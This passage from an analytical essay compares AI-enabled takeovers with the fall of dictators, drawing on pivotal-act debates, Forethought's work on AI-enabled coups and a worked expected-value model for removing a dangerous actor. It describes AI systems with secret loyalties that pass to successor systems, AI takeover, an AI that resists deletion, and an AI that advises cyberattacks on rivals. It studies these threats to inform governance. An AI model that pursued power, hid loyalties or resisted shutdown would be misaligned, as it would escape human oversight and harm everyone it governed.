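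Much of the harm, in his view, would come before anyone carried out the act. Competitors who heard of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Members of the group would start to distrust colleagues who had doubts. If the group did get a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before others could stop them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's work on dictatorships makes this plausible, since it suggests that rulers often respond to threats that nobody has carried out yet.

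Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the change over many actions by many people and institutions. He admitted this would be harder to coordinate but thought it might require less extreme risks.

Commenters on his first article replied that people who favour a pivotal act have usually given up on persuading governments. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Defenders of pivotal acts also object to general rules such as "heroism never makes a big difference", because AGI would be unprecedented and might be the exception.

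They have a point, since a cooperative process that never starts protects nobody. But they are arguing about how to win. After winning, a group that had disabled all its rivals would control the world's most powerful technology, and no other organisation could remove the group from power. Michels's theory of oligarchy is most worrying in that situation, however good the group's intentions.

### The day after taking over

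*So you've taken over the world* is an essay addressed to an imagined reader who has done so. The reader ran an AI project a few weeks ahead of its competitors. On a superhuman AI's advice, the reader crippled the competitors' research with cyberattacks to avoid an estimated 25 percent chance of everyone dying, then built enough robots to control the world. The essay treats the takeover as a sign that something has gone horribly wrong, but considers what the winner should do next.

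Many of the dangers are familiar from dictatorships. Advisers may be too frightened to be honest, power may distort the winner's judgement, and everything depends on one person's health. A new danger is that the AI may be brilliant at strategy but unreliable about what the winner ought to do.

The essay proposes that the winner choose a council of admired people on the first day and give it a short constitution. The council would take charge after a month unless the winner had changed the plan. During that month, the winner should also guarantee important rights and work out a better interim government. Throughout, the winner should avoid long-term commitments, or at least leave a way for a large majority to reverse them.

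The council would protect the world if the winner died, but not if the winner became corrupt, since a corrupt winner could change the plan. The winner also picks the council's members. Khomeini's Revolutionary Council was full of his allies too, and it did not restrain him.

The essay also makes a more promising suggestion, that the winner could make some people so secure that even an angry ruler could not destroy them. It recommends this as a way to get honest advice, but this protection might also ease the commitment problem, because people whom the ruler can't harm are better able to hold the ruler to a promise.

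According to the essay, giving up power in a hurry could lead to terrible mistakes, but every day of holding on to it does more harm. Any ruler who wants to delay an election can cite the danger of haste, as Delcy Rodríguez has done in Venezuela.

### Rulers who need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are concerned with winners who don't mean well. They work for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they consider AI that is better than the top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. They argue that it could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy, in three ways:

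- a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him
- someone builds AI systems with a secret loyalty, and those systems pass it on to the later systems they help to design
- a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, take over military robots or plan a coup.

According to selectorate theory, rulers neglect the public when they need only a few supporters. A ruler with enough loyal machines might need almost none. He could replace strikers, would not depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and could discard the allies who had helped him into office. Davidson and his co-authors think he might stay in power indefinitely and leave AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future. If so, his rule could last much longer than the average past dictatorship, because most of those regimes fell when people inside or outside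 them stopped cooperating.

Anyone who removed such a ruler would face a version of the dilemma over Iraq's officials. The AI systems that had served him might also run the power grid and pay pensions. Shutting them all down could leave the country without a working state, but keeping them could leave a hidden loyalty in place. Judging individuals by their conduct would have been fairer to Baathist schoolteachers, but it would not help much with AI systems. Thousands of copies of one system share whatever loyalty its builders gave it, and all of them may behave well until they have a chance to act on it. The new government would have to investigate how the builders trained the system, and perhaps replace it with one from an independent supplier.

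Having that supplier ready beforehand would be much easier. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to search their systems for secret loyalties and to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Forethought acknowledges that a leader already on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that no one could remove all of them alone.

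### A human victor or an AI one

Defeating an AI system makes things better only if whoever wins is better than the AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad than rule by a person who had used AI to take over.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and that everyday life sometimes still does. Developers can try to reward only good behaviour in AI, and can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He adds that people who would seize the whole world are probably more ruthless than average. They might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely of an AI, and they might make enormous mistakes that a more capable system would avoid.

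Davidson himself gives several strong arguments on the other side. If an AI has seized power, its training failed in at least one important way. Its values might be very strange, while most people at least care about things like happiness and friendship. Future systems may also learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and might fill the future with things that are worth little to anyone. Davidson replies that training could fail to make an AI obedient but still give it fairly good values.

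That is possible, but his argument relies heavily on the good behaviour of AI models in early 2025, and trainers can reward only what looks like good behaviour to them. History gives some support to his pessimism about humans, but it can't tell us about the AI half of the comparison. Leopold II's record in Belgium and the Congo suggests that the limits on a ruler matter at least as much as his character, and a person with a loyal AI army would face hardly any limits.

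One could also argue that seizing power with AI would take more technical foresight and less desire to dominate others than it took in the past, so the winners might be less cruel than earlier dictators. There are no cases to test this against. But Davidson may be right, which is a reason not to give one group unlimited power in order to defeat an AI.

### Authority with an expiry date

The philosopher William MacAskill wants major new institutions for governing superintelligent AI to be explicitly temporary, lapsing after a fixed period unless their members reauthorise them. This would make hurried early decisions less likely to become permanent.

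MacAskill, working with Hadshar, takes Intelsat as his model. This American-led international project built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. He thinks other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

The United States had a reason to renegotiate with Intelsat's other members, however, because it needed their stations and customers to run a global telephone network. A victor with overwhelming AI might not need anything from anyone. An expiry date alone is weak protection. Rodríguez, for example, stayed in office after her mandate ran out.

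Someone other than the victor therefore has to be able to enforce the deadline. This might be easier with AI than with an army, if the victor's systems run on equipment that several parties control. Suppose five governments each hold part of the computing power that an interim authority needs, and it can't operate without at least three of them. If three refuse to renew its mandate, it loses its main source of power without a fight. But the five would have to set this up before the contest ended, while the future victor still needed them, and make sure the victor couldn't secretly build its own data centres.

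### Testing the comparison with fallen dictators

In some ways the history of fallen dictators is too optimistic a guide to the defeat of an AI system. A dead ruler can't come back, but an AI system could survive as a copy on a computer that nobody has found. Even if the victors deleted every copy, another developer could build something similar with the same methods and hardware. Removing a dangerous AI system may be more like removing a leader than ending a regime, because the companies, data centres and commercial pressures that produced it could remain, as the Revolutionary Guards did after Ali Khamenei's death.

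In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Unlike Saddam Hussein, an AI system acting alone might leave behind no dismissed officers and no community that felt shut out of power. If so, the victors would not need to pay followers or worry that punishing them would start a revolt.

That advantage would shrink if the AI had human partners or if many people had come to depend on it. A group that had used AI to seize power would also leave behind supporters who stood to lose from its removal. Persuading an AI system to stop fighting looks hard, too. The Polish communists gave up power partly because they could expect a decent future without it. An AI that expects its enemies to delete it has no such reason to give up, and it might not believe a promise to spare it.

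The evidence about winners is probably more relevant, because the winners may well be people. Governments that defeat an armed challenger tend to become less democratic, and a war against an AI system would give them an unusually good excuse for emergency powers. The commitment problem between victorious allies could also be worse, because the balance of power between them might change in weeks if one had a better, self-improving AI.

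The base rates can't be carried over at all, because nobody has yet had to rebuild a country after an AI takeover.

### An illustrative choice

Even without reliable probabilities, a calculation can show which assumptions matter most. Suppose that a dangerous actor, human or AI, is about to become too strong to remove. Score a good political order at 100, a new oppressive one at 30 and a catastrophe at 0. If removal leads to a good order 25 percent of the time and to an oppressive one otherwise, its value is:

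0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5

Assume that inaction leads either to catastrophe, with probability c, or to a good order. It is then worth 100 × (1 − c), so removal is better only if c is above 52.5 percent. Now suppose that planning for the aftermath raises the chance of a good order from 25 to 45 percent:

0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 30 = 61.5

With a good plan, the risk of catastrophe needed to justify removal falls to 38.5 percent. With these numbers, a planned removal is justified when the risk is, say, 45 percent, even though an unplanned one would do more harm than good. But in *So you've taken over the world*, the AI estimated the risk at only 25 percent, so by the same numbers the winner should not have attacked, even with a good plan.

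All of these numbers are invented. The 25 percent is slightly above the share of forcibly ended dictatorships that gave way to democracy, but no study has measured how much planning improves the odds, and the gain of 20 points may be far too generous. The thresholds also change a lot with the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Removal is better if the risk of catastrophe exceeds (no planning) | The same, with planning |
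|---|---|---|
| Original example | 52.5% | 38.5% |
| Only 60% of attempts succeed, and a failed one is worth 20 | 63.5% | 55.1% |
| The oppressive order is permanent and worth only 5 | 71.3% | 52.3% |
| Inaction without catastrophe is worth only 70 | 32.1% | 12.1% |

Failed attempts matter because an actor who survives one may retaliate or become harder to remove. The chance of failure also makes planning for the aftermath less valuable, since the plan is useless if the contest is lost. The row with a permanent oppressive order may be the most relevant to AI. A score of 30 is reasonable if people can expect to outlive a dictatorship, but not if its rulers can use AI to hold power forever.

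The last row favours removal because, if the ruler stays, the world may be far from good even if no further catastrophe comes. Someone living under a murderous government would reasonably score that outcome well below 100.

The example also leaves out the chance that removal itself causes the catastrophe, for instance by starting a nuclear war. It assumes that people who wait do nothing, although they could negotiate, strengthen their defences or improve their plan. It also keeps c fixed, although an actor who learns that others intend to remove it may become more dangerous. The estimate of c might come from the person who would rule afterwards, or from an AI that would benefit from the attack, so someone with nothing to gain should check it before anyone acts.
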